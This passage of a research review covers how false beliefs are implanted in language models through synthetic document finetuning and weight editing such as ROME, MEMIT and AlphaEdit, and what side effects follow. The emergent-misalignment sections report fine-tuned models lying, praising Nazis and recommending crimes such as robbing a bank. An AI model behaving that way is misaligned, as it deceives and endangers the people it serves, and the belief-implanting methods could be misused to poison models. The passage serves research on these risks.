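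### Changes in related beliefs

A model that accepts that cakes bake at 450°F should also revise its beliefs about related statements, but not unrelated ones. A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this with probes on two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Its author implanted three egregious claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the idea that the result of a calculation depends on where in the world someone does it.

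The probe is a simple one. Subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true statements gives a direction, w. For a new statement with activations a, the probability that it is true is

p = σ(w · a)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each implanted claim, the author wrote 20 related statements that should become more likely and the negations of those statements. For the dwarf planet, one related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. There were also 20 unrelated statements, such as one about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

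In the smaller model, belief in the target claim spread to related statements. After the cake training, the probability of the target claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80 and that of the related statements from 0.48 to 0.75. But the probabilities of some unrelated statements changed too. These were more stable in the larger model, where related beliefs hardly changed in two of the three cases. For example, the probability of the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, while that of the related statements fell from 0.47 to 0.45. Only belief in the mathematics claim clearly spread to related statements. The probability of the claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94, that of the related statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and that of their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28.

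These results are preliminary because each group had only 20 statements. They suggest that a model can accept a claim without accepting its consequences. That would make the model inconsistent without making it worse at reasoning in general.

Beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 were no more stable than those in the middle. Related statements that started with low probabilities rose the most, and negations that started with high probabilities fell the most. This could be partly because a probability near 0 has little room to move except upwards, but unrelated statements showed no such pattern.

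The author also tested 40 simple true and false statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The original 8-billion-weight model gave the true ones an average probability of 0.90 and the false ones 0.02, a gap of 0.88. Training on false documents narrowed the gap to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe after training did not restore it. Training on travel-booking dialogues or helpful conversations left the gap almost unchanged. The author concluded that false facts specifically make truth harder to read from the activations.

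The third control makes that conclusion doubtful. Training on mathematics problems narrowed the gap to 0.75, more than the cake documents did. A change of subject and style can therefore have a similar effect without any false facts. Separating this effect from that of false facts would require synthetic documents of the same kind about true claims, which the post did not include.

The models also lost separation between true and false statements in different ways. In the larger model, the truth scores of true statements fell to between 0.70 and 0.83, while those of false statements hardly changed. In the smaller model, the scores of true statements stayed the same, but those of false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18.

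### Invented things that seem real

A more specific side effect appears when researchers ask models about things that do not exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call it reality drift. They ask a model whether something is real or fictional, write the beginning of its answer ("It is"), and compare the probabilities of the two possible endings:

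b = P(real) / [P(real) + P(fictional)]

The separation is the average of b for real things minus its average for invented things. It is 1 if the model tells them apart perfectly and 0 if it can't tell them apart. The invented things include a drug called tavoxidine and a company called Orrenhaus Labs, neither of which appears in the training documents.

Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger used a version of this measure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. Accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by no more than the noise. But the separation between real things and unfamiliar invented ones fell from 0.938 to 0.620.

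The drop came entirely from invented things, which the original model gave an average probability of 0.008 of being real and the trained models gave 0.343. The average for real things rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963. The trained models could still recognise the Irrawaddy as a river, but they were much more likely to accept the nonexistent Ondari River as real. Separation fell less for well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

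This harm differs from the one Musk described. The models did no worse on the mathematics test and kept their confidence in real things, but they became more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real. They might therefore answer a question about a nonexistent treaty as if the treaty existed.

A likely cause is that the documents describe invented researchers, institutions and events without hedging, so a model can predict the text better by treating unfamiliar names as real. This could happen even if the central claim were true, since generated documents about a real discovery might also contain made-up experts.

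Sutradhar and Roger found less drift when they trained one model on documents about many claims, with the relevant claim in the prompt each time. They also included documents about true facts and ordinary questions answered by the original model. With this training, the separation for unfamiliar inventions was 0.842. The procedures differed in too many ways to identify what helped, but the result shows that training on synthetic documents doesn't have to lower the separation as much as single-claim training did.

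Nutter and colleagues found larger effects when they trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing AI systems with unusual habits. On average, the probability the model gave to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53%, and to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. Starting each document with a tag excluded from the loss, as Slocum and colleagues do, removed much of this drift but also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

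Their probes of the same models gave different results. The average probability for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while that for invented things rose only from 45% to 50%. The models' answers suggest that they became gullible, whereas their activations suggest that they became less sure of what is real. Both measures show that the models distinguish real things from invented ones less well, but it would be unwise to rely on either to determine exactly how the models changed.

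### The same falsehoods with less damage

Nutter and colleagues also tested whether the false content causes these side effects. Researchers usually apply SDF after post-training, the stage in which a model trained on raw text learns to hold conversations and follow instructions. Training the model on raw documents again could disrupt what it learned in post-training, even if the documents were true.

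To separate these effects, they trained a LoRA correction on the model from before post-training and then added it to the finished chat model, which they call grafting. The grafted model is θ + Δ, where θ is the chat model's weights and Δ is the correction. The documents are the same as in ordinary SDF, and only the model trained on them differs.

One comparison used five of the false claims from the Negation Neglect study, including those about Ed Sheeran and the queen's Python textbook. Ordinary SDF produced stronger belief than grafting, so the comparison also included an earlier checkpoint from the ordinary run, when the model's belief was about as strong as the grafted model's. All scores in the table are out of 100.

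| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Real–invented separation | Strength of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, earlier checkpoint | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted correction | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

At similar levels of belief, ordinary SDF lowered capability by 12.6 points and grafting lowered it by 0.8. The grafted model came to accept the same falsehoods, so neither the falsehoods by themselves nor their conflict with earlier knowledge can explain most of the loss from ordinary SDF.

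The last column shows how decisively a model prefers one thing to another. Nutter and colleagues ask the model to choose between pairs from a list of 500 items, fit a model of its preferences, and average |2P − 1|, where P is the probability of choosing the first item in a pair. The original model's score of 65.3 means that the preferred item wins about 83% of the time on average. With ordinary SDF, this falls to about 65%. This measure of coherence does not depend on the implanted facts, but a model could also score low because it has only weak preferences among many of the items.

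Sutradhar and Roger, by contrast, found no measurable capability loss, but they tested only knowledge, science and mathematics. Nutter and colleagues' average includes following formatting instructions and using software tools, skills that depend heavily on post-training. The models and training documents also differed. Chat models trained on raw documents sometimes run on into stray text instead of ending their answers, another sign that this training can disturb conversational habits.

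The training method can greatly affect even a model's mathematical ability. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained all the weights of a chat model, without LoRA, on documents about an AI's concern for animals. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%. At one-fifth of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the model scored 87% but expressed the trained behaviour less strongly. When the researchers instead trained the model on the documents before the usual post-training, it scored 92% and showed almost no reality drift.

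Results were similar across the training stages of another model, OLMo-3-32B. Corrections learned before post-training preserved most of the real–invented separation and all of the strength of preferences, while corrections learned at any later stage damaged both. Ordinary SDF did less harm to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion weights, reducing separation from 83.8 to 77.0. Belief in the documents' invented subjects was also weaker in this model, possibly because the researchers had not tuned the training for its size.

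This affects how well SDF can stand in for ordinary false text. Most falsehoods from the web enter a model during pre-training, mixed with large amounts of other text, and post-training follows. SDF on a finished chat model concentrates thousands of documents on one claim, at the stage where raw text is most disruptive. Its side effects therefore probably overstate how much the same falsehood would harm general ability if the model had been trained on it earlier, though the false belief itself could be just as strong.

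## Overwriting single facts inside a model's weights

Knowledge editing can change one of a model's beliefs using only a short statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", whereas synthetic document finetuning takes thousands of documents. A program calculates a change to a few of the model's weight matrices and adds it directly. Researchers developed the technique to correct outdated or mistaken facts without retraining, but they often test it on falsehoods, because a model is unlikely to have learned those already. Many of the edited models lost general abilities, and some broke down completely.

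### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to get a list of numbers k, and multiplies k by a second matrix W to get the output v. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat W as a memory in which the key k identifies a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value v = Wk contains the model's information about it.

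Their evidence came from interfering with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, as it completed 1,000 factual statements. They first added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward outputs mattered much more than attention outputs.

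Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes one key return a new value. It finds k by averaging the subject's key over many short, random contexts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here Wk is the value the layer returned for k before the edit, so v − Wk is the required correction. The matrix C measures how strongly other keys point along each direction, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by v − Wk multiplied by kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k.

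Suppose keys have only two components, and other facts use the first heavily and the second rarely, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the edited key is (1, 1), a fact with the key (1, 0) receives 0.01/1.01 of the correction, or about 1%, while a fact with the key (0, 1) receives 99%. ROME disturbs the stored facts as little as possible overall by writing into directions that few of them use, but it can still damage a fact that depends on one of those directions.

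### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its change to one matrix, for a first round of edits, as

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R contains the correction for each. K₀ contains keys for knowledge the model should keep, usually from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The formula minimises the total squared error on new and old facts together, so it allows some damage to the old ones to store the new ones.

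AlphaEdit, the method Fang and colleagues propose, is meant to avoid that compromise. It finds the directions in which the keys in K₀ have almost no component and builds a matrix P that removes everything else from the update. If the keys have no component at all in those directions, ΔPK₀ = 0 and their values stay the same. In the two-component example, AlphaEdit would write only into the second component, which would leave the fact with the key (1, 0) untouched but also make it impossible to edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that the projection weakens edits whose keys lie largely in protected directions.

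After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Random choice would score 50%.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

An edit that makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" should also change related answers. The model should now place the tower in Italy, but its answers about the tower's height and designer should stay the same. Its directions from the Louvre to the tower should include travel to Italy.

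Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built tests for such consequences. They counted only edits that had worked and questions whose supporting facts the model knew beforehand. The table illustrates five of their six tests with the Eiffel Tower, but the scores are averages over their own edits. The first score is the lowest for any model and method, and the rest are for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

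| Test | Example question after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Which city is *La dame de fer* in? | at least 86.8% |
| Logical consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | 26.5% |
| Edit combined with a fact about the new answer | Which river runs through the Eiffel Tower's city? | 37.9% |
| Subject reached through another fact | Which city has Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | 37.7% |
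| Facts that should not change | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 37.6% |

The sixth test checks that adding an item to a list, such as a new sibling, does not erase the others. The last row of the table is perhaps the most worrying, since it covers facts about the subject that the edit should not affect. Larger models did better, but the average across all tests and types of edit was still only 38% to 66%.

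When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, only 20.5% of the answers still gave the old fact. In 45%, the model replied with something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. A simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into the weights.

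This is partly because ROME attaches the new value to the subject's key. Someone who asks what stands at the north-west end of the Champ de Mars in Paris doesn't mention the tower, so the model may never produce the edited key and can still answer "the Eiffel Tower".

In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness with pairs of edits. The first might change Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second might change Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The second edit should cancel the first, but ROME and MEMIT left the earlier fact's probability almost unchanged. On an indirect test, models edited with these two methods preferred the newer fact in at most about 2% of cases.

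Li and colleagues also edited two facts connected by a third. They changed the language of *Hamlet* to French and Shakespeare's language to German, intending to leave unchanged the fact that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the probability of the connecting fact fell by 81% on average. Losing that fact removes the contradiction between the two edits, but it also makes the model less accurate about something true.

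Other evidence can also override an edit. *CRANE* (2026) describes image-reasoning models given a new fact that contradicts the picture. In their written reasoning, the models typically describe the picture using their original knowledge, note the conflict and then reject the new fact. This pattern is clearest when the new fact is in the prompt, where damage to the weights cannot be the cause.

### When the right answer is undefined

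Some of these failures are plain errors, but in other cases it is unclear what the edited model should say. For example, an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not specify whether engineers moved it there last year or Gustave Eiffel's company built it there in 1889. If it was moved, old photographs should still show it in Paris. If it was built in Rome, the model needs a different history of the Paris exhibition for which the tower was built.

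*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem of many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which of these worlds is closest to ours. More drastic edits are even harder. Teaching a model that the Moon is made of cheese leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and whether NASA lied about it.

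The right response to a new claim also depends on what the model already believes and where the claim came from. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and what the evidence was, but an editing program usually receives only the sentence. Synthetic documents supply much of this context, which may help explain why they implanted beliefs more deeply than AlphaEdit did.

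Despite this difficulty, some failures are clear. The tower is now in Italy in every version of the story above, so an edited model that places it elsewhere is wrong. Hase and colleagues also built an artificial setting in which the correct revision is known. They trained a small language model from scratch on noisy sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates exactly how much new information should change the probability of each related fact. The edited language model learned the new fact, but its probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the correct ones.

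### Damage to general ability

In January 2024, Gu, Xu and colleagues reported in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that editing also affected skills unrelated to the edited facts. They applied four methods to three models and tested them on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarising and question answering. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. A single edit with one older method, which alters individual neurons, reduced scores on every task to almost zero.

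They attributed the harm to excessive weight change. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the numbers in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original size, and after 15 edits, 52.2% of them had. When they kept only the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes, the edits kept over 94% of their effectiveness and did less harm on most tasks.

The same month, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described two stages of decline. At first, the model slowly forgets earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses the ability to write coherently, recall edited facts or accept new edits.

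A single ROME edit can break a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 37 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens. In the worst case for Llama 2 7B, one edit raised perplexity from 37 to 7,751 and lowered accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense from 78% to 51%, about chance. Yang and colleagues call this model collapse, though it does not involve training on model output.

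Such edits were rare. Among the thousands in CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, ROME broke GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 in 21. Averaging results over many edits had hidden these cases, and checking a few unrelated facts could miss them too. One edit changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It passed that check perfectly but raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275.

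Later work has mostly concerned long sequences of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed AlphaEdit's main success rates after 2,000 edits but found that the edited models wrote incoherent text, possibly because of a fault in the published code. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 99% after 2,000 edits to 49% after 5,000. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test scored from 0 to 1, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. Random guessing should score higher, so the model had probably stopped answering properly, not just forgotten facts. The model also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

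Not every model followed this pattern. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48% after 5,000 edits but rose back to 98% after 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out measurement error. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, two models with somewhat different internal designs.

AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this decline because its projection is only approximate. Preserved keys use almost every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its measured use falls below a small threshold. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the resulting disturbance to preserved knowledge grows with the number of edits and is often larger than with MEMIT.

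The usual tests overstate success even for single edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared standard evaluation with one closer to real use, applying each edit to a fresh copy of a 7-billion-weight chat model. On one set of questions, ROME's success rate fell from 96% under the standard evaluation to 74% under the more realistic one, and MEMIT's fell from 95% to 69%. Some edits that earlier studies counted as implanted beliefs may therefore not have changed what a user would see.

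### False facts or large changes?

Most of these experiments used false or arbitrary facts, but falsehood alone may not explain the damage. Yang and colleagues found that equal numbers of false facts can have very different effects. They took the 107 CounterFact edits that had broken at least one model and 107 ordinary false edits from the same set, then applied each group in sequence to Llama 2 with ROME.

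After the ordinary edits, perplexity was 37.5, up from 37.25, and accuracy on the common-sense test was 78.0%, down from 78.5%. After the harmful edits, perplexity exceeded 100 billion and accuracy was close to chance. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject of most harmful edits was a single common word at the start of the prompt. In Llama 2, an edit that broke the model changed the weights far more than an ordinary edit did.

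Yang and colleagues did not establish why those changes were so large. One possible reason is that ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k. If that number is unusually small for some subject, the calculated change can be enormous, whether or not the new fact is true. GPT-J produced meaningless text and scored close to chance after ROME was used to teach it the true fact that Elon Musk acquired Twitter.

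How edits are combined also matters. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared adding 10,000 false facts from CounterFact to Llama 3 8B in one calculation with adding the same facts one after another. Editing still worked well when the facts were added together, but performance was much worse when they were added in sequence.

Other methods have also reduced the damage, although the facts they inserted were no truer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general ability declines as edits disturb the directions in which the original weight matrices act most strongly. Protecting those directions preserved much of that ability through up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026), which changes different weights for different facts, kept most scores close to their original level after 10,000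 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores facts in separate entries for short word sequences, and its model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 false edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught false facts by training on stories and reasoning, without lowering MMLU scores.

Restoring a true fact does not necessarily repair the model either. Using questions with several correct answers, such as which awards a person had received, Li and colleagues replaced a correct answer with another one, then edited the correct answer back in. With ROME on GPT-J, the final edit almost always succeeded, but 67% to 79% of the other correct answers were less probable than in the original model. Some of this drop may be due to the restored answer taking a larger share of the probability. Editing in several correct answers together,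 with MEMIT, reduced the figure to below 4%.

Half of the edits in Cohen and colleagues' ripple tests were true facts recently added to Wikidata, and the other half were invented. Models often failed to apply the consequences of both kinds. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of truth, because the recent facts were mostly new to the models, while the invented ones were meant to replace something the models already knew.

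Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) studied that difference in *In Praise of Stubbornness*. They trained GPT models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 more, and checked how many of the original 2,000 the models remembered. When the added facts were new, the smallest model kept about 93% accuracy on the original facts after ordinary fine-tuning. When the added facts contradicted ones the model had learned, its accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. The larger models showed the same pattern.

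The harmless new facts were fictional, for example that the mother tongue of the invented Sylvan Myrthil is Sylvan. In this experiment, then, the harm came from contradicting earlier knowledge, and falsity alone did little. However, with full fine-tuning the models needed twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictions, so their weights may have changed more. The extra passes can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also appeared with LoRA under identical training settings. Even then, the contradictions may have changed the weights more because they were more surprising. The models might also have learned to give unexpected answers to questions of this kind.

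None of these experiments compared true and false edits that changed the weights by the same amount. A better control would use surprising true facts and match the size and direction of the weight changes as closely as possible. For facts the model already predicts correctly, the layer would already return nearly the right value, so v − Wk would be small and ROME would hardly change the weights.

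## Training a model to assert what it still represents as false

Edited models often give the new answer to a direct question but the old one to an indirect question. Fine-tuning on wrong answers can similarly leave a model stating a falsehood while its activations or multiple-choice probabilities still favour the truth. This is the closest experimental counterpart to Musk's example of HAL, which knows the truth but has to hide it. Some models trained this way kept most of their general ability but gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

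### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this kind of spread in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The test questions were open-ended, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model graded the answers. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

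Training on secure code didn't have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users had requested it for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on the teaching version, but only when test prompts resembled the teaching requests, and then in 7.1% of answers.

Insecure code is harmful without being false, so these experiments don't show how training on falsehoods affects a model. Testing that requires training a model on wrong answers that aren't malicious.

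### Wrong advice, mathematics and trivia

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct answers. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

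Bad medical advice is dangerous as well as false, so a model could learn from it that the assistant is willing to hurt people. Wrong mathematics better separates falsehood from harm, since a wrong answer to a school problem hurts nobody. Runjin Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on invalid mathematical solutions also made a model more inclined to "evil" behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later built on this result.

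Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of false trivia called Obvious Lies. They instructed models to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and to answer all other requests truthfully and helpfully. The models answered, for example, that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun and that the Korean War began in 1776. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such answers, keeping the instruction in the training prompts. When the test prompts contained the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's. Before training, it gave almost no misaligned answers under this instruction.

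The gap between 11.6% and 21.6% suggests that something other than falsity matters, because both sets of answers were false. The researchers had five models answer the same trivia questions wrongly, then ranked the answers by DeepSeek-V3.1's average loss on them, a measure of how surprising they were. They built five training sets, from the least to the most surprising answers. With the instruction in both training and test prompts, misaligned answers rose from 0.2% after training on the least surprising set to 8.7% after the fourth, then fell to 7.4% after the fifth. When they left the instruction out of training, the rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for all five sets. Surprise therefore had a clear effect only when the training prompt included the instruction, which gave the model a reason for the wrong answers.

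### Learning the character behind the answers

The leading explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would give the training answers. Pre-training includes text by and about liars, cynics and people who give reckless advice, and a model that predicts such text well must represent these characters in some way. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could teach the model to give wrong answers only about cars, but making one of these characters more active in general would lower the loss just as well. The bad behaviour then spreads because the character also behaves badly in other ways. Joshi and colleagues similarly proposed that models group truthful and untruthful authors, to explain why training on false answers about one subject made a model less truthful about others.

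Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features drawn from 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. The researchers ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether their answers improved.

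Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the fine-tuning domains studied.

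Several of the other features involve sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active after training on obvious errors, while training on subtle errors activated one for understatement. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors. Training on wrong data can therefore strengthen several characters at once, and factual errors and recommendations of illegal acts may come from different ones.

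Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned in many of the subjects, and in its written reasoning it sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another character that wasn't ChatGPT. In the earlier experiments, the training answers came from a model that researchers had told to be wrong, so the text might have carried traces of that model's attitude. The o3-mini result helps to rule out that explanation, because the only signal in reinforcement learning is a score.

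A measured drop in honesty also fits this explanation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on *The MASK Benchmark*, the test for lying, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding a direction associated with honesty, found in the model before that training, raised the score to 79.4%. The same change reduced the share of misaligned answers only from 40.7% to 24.2%, so dishonesty was at most part of the problem.

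A simple change of character only partly describes the outcome, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies a good deal between test questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

Errors that people make naturally may also have less effect than errors written deliberately. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human answers, including incorrect mathematical solutions, the toxic persona feature was barely active. Less than 1% of answers were misaligned once the researchers excluded incoherent models. But incoherence appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, even with good human answers, so the models that stayed coherent may not have learned much from the errors. Training on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly reworded caused less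 incoherence and misalignment, which again suggests that unfamiliar wording contributes to both.

### Five grades of wrongness

If the model learns about a character from the wrong answers, what it learns should depend on its own beliefs. Someone who confidently gives a plausible wrong answer may be mistaken, but an answer the model strongly disbelieves looks more like a lie or a joke. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore tested whether models became more misaligned when they disbelieved their training answers more strongly.

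The researchers used questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told a model to answer each question wrongly, then to rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided the answers into five grades. They removed the instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

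A smaller model was asked where to see the Eiffel Tower. Its grade 1 answer was Madrid, its grade 3 answer was London, and its grade 5 answer was that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The correct answer to one of the math problems is 90% of 120, or 108. The grade 1 solution sets up this calculation correctly but gives 110. The grade 5 solution replaces half with double and 90% with 10%, then multiplies by 0.5 instead of 0.1 and gets 240.

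The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each grade in each subject, and further copies on correct answers. The copy trained on grade 1 mathematics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time, and the copy trained on grade 5 did so more than 60% of the time. In all four subjects, copies were more misaligned when the original model had given their training answers less probability. The correlation was above 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and above 0.7 on a second set, which the researchers call the AISI questions after the UK's AI Security Institute.

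The model mostly kept its general abilities. Training on trivia somewhat lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and training on cooking made it somewhat worse at following instructions, but neither effect grew steadily as the training data became more wrong.

After training, the models' answers to open questions were about as wrong as their training data, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth. The researchers call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. They also measured how far the models moved along eight persona vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with character traits. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased most, and the increases were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

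### One false fact, taught in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a more realistic test than training a model on answers about a floating Eiffel Tower. They changed one fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly favoured the true version. These included facts about Brexit, the legalisation of cannabis in Germany and the world's largest ocean.

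For each fact they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version. One of the Brexit questions was about whether a British phone plan would cover a trip to Paris. They then produced two sets of false answers. For the first set, they told a model to answer incorrectly, as if Remain had won the 2016 referendum by 52% to 48%, and never to acknowledge that this was false. For the second, they described a world in which Remain had won, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Again they removed the instructions before training, so any difference had to come from the answers.

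On the AISI questions, the models trained on answers from the coherent story were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts and about equally misaligned for the one about mitochondria. On the questions from Betley and colleagues, they were less misaligned for all 12. The difference was largest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was almost zero for facts such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

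To measure how much the model still believed the truth, the researchers used a linear probe that gives each statement a truth score. They calculated

m = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for unrelated prompts. If the true statements about a fact average 1.5, the false ones 0.5 and σ is 0.5, then m = 2, and the truth still leads by two standard deviations. A negative m means that the probe rates the false version as more true.

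Among the models trained on answers written to the instruction, misalignment rose with m, with a correlation of 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The 0.96 appears to exclude Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its m predicted. Most models trained on the story had a negative m, meaning they had largely accepted the false version, and they were also less misaligned.

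Filters for harmful text would have missed this risk. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most about 2% of any set of false answers, and GPT-4o flagged about 1%. Both flagged at least three-quarters of the answers in datasets of dangerous medical and financial advice. Persona vectors did detect the false answers, scoring them higher than true ones for hallucination and dishonesty, but gave little indication of which of the two sets would cause more misalignment.

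### How far disbelief explains the harm

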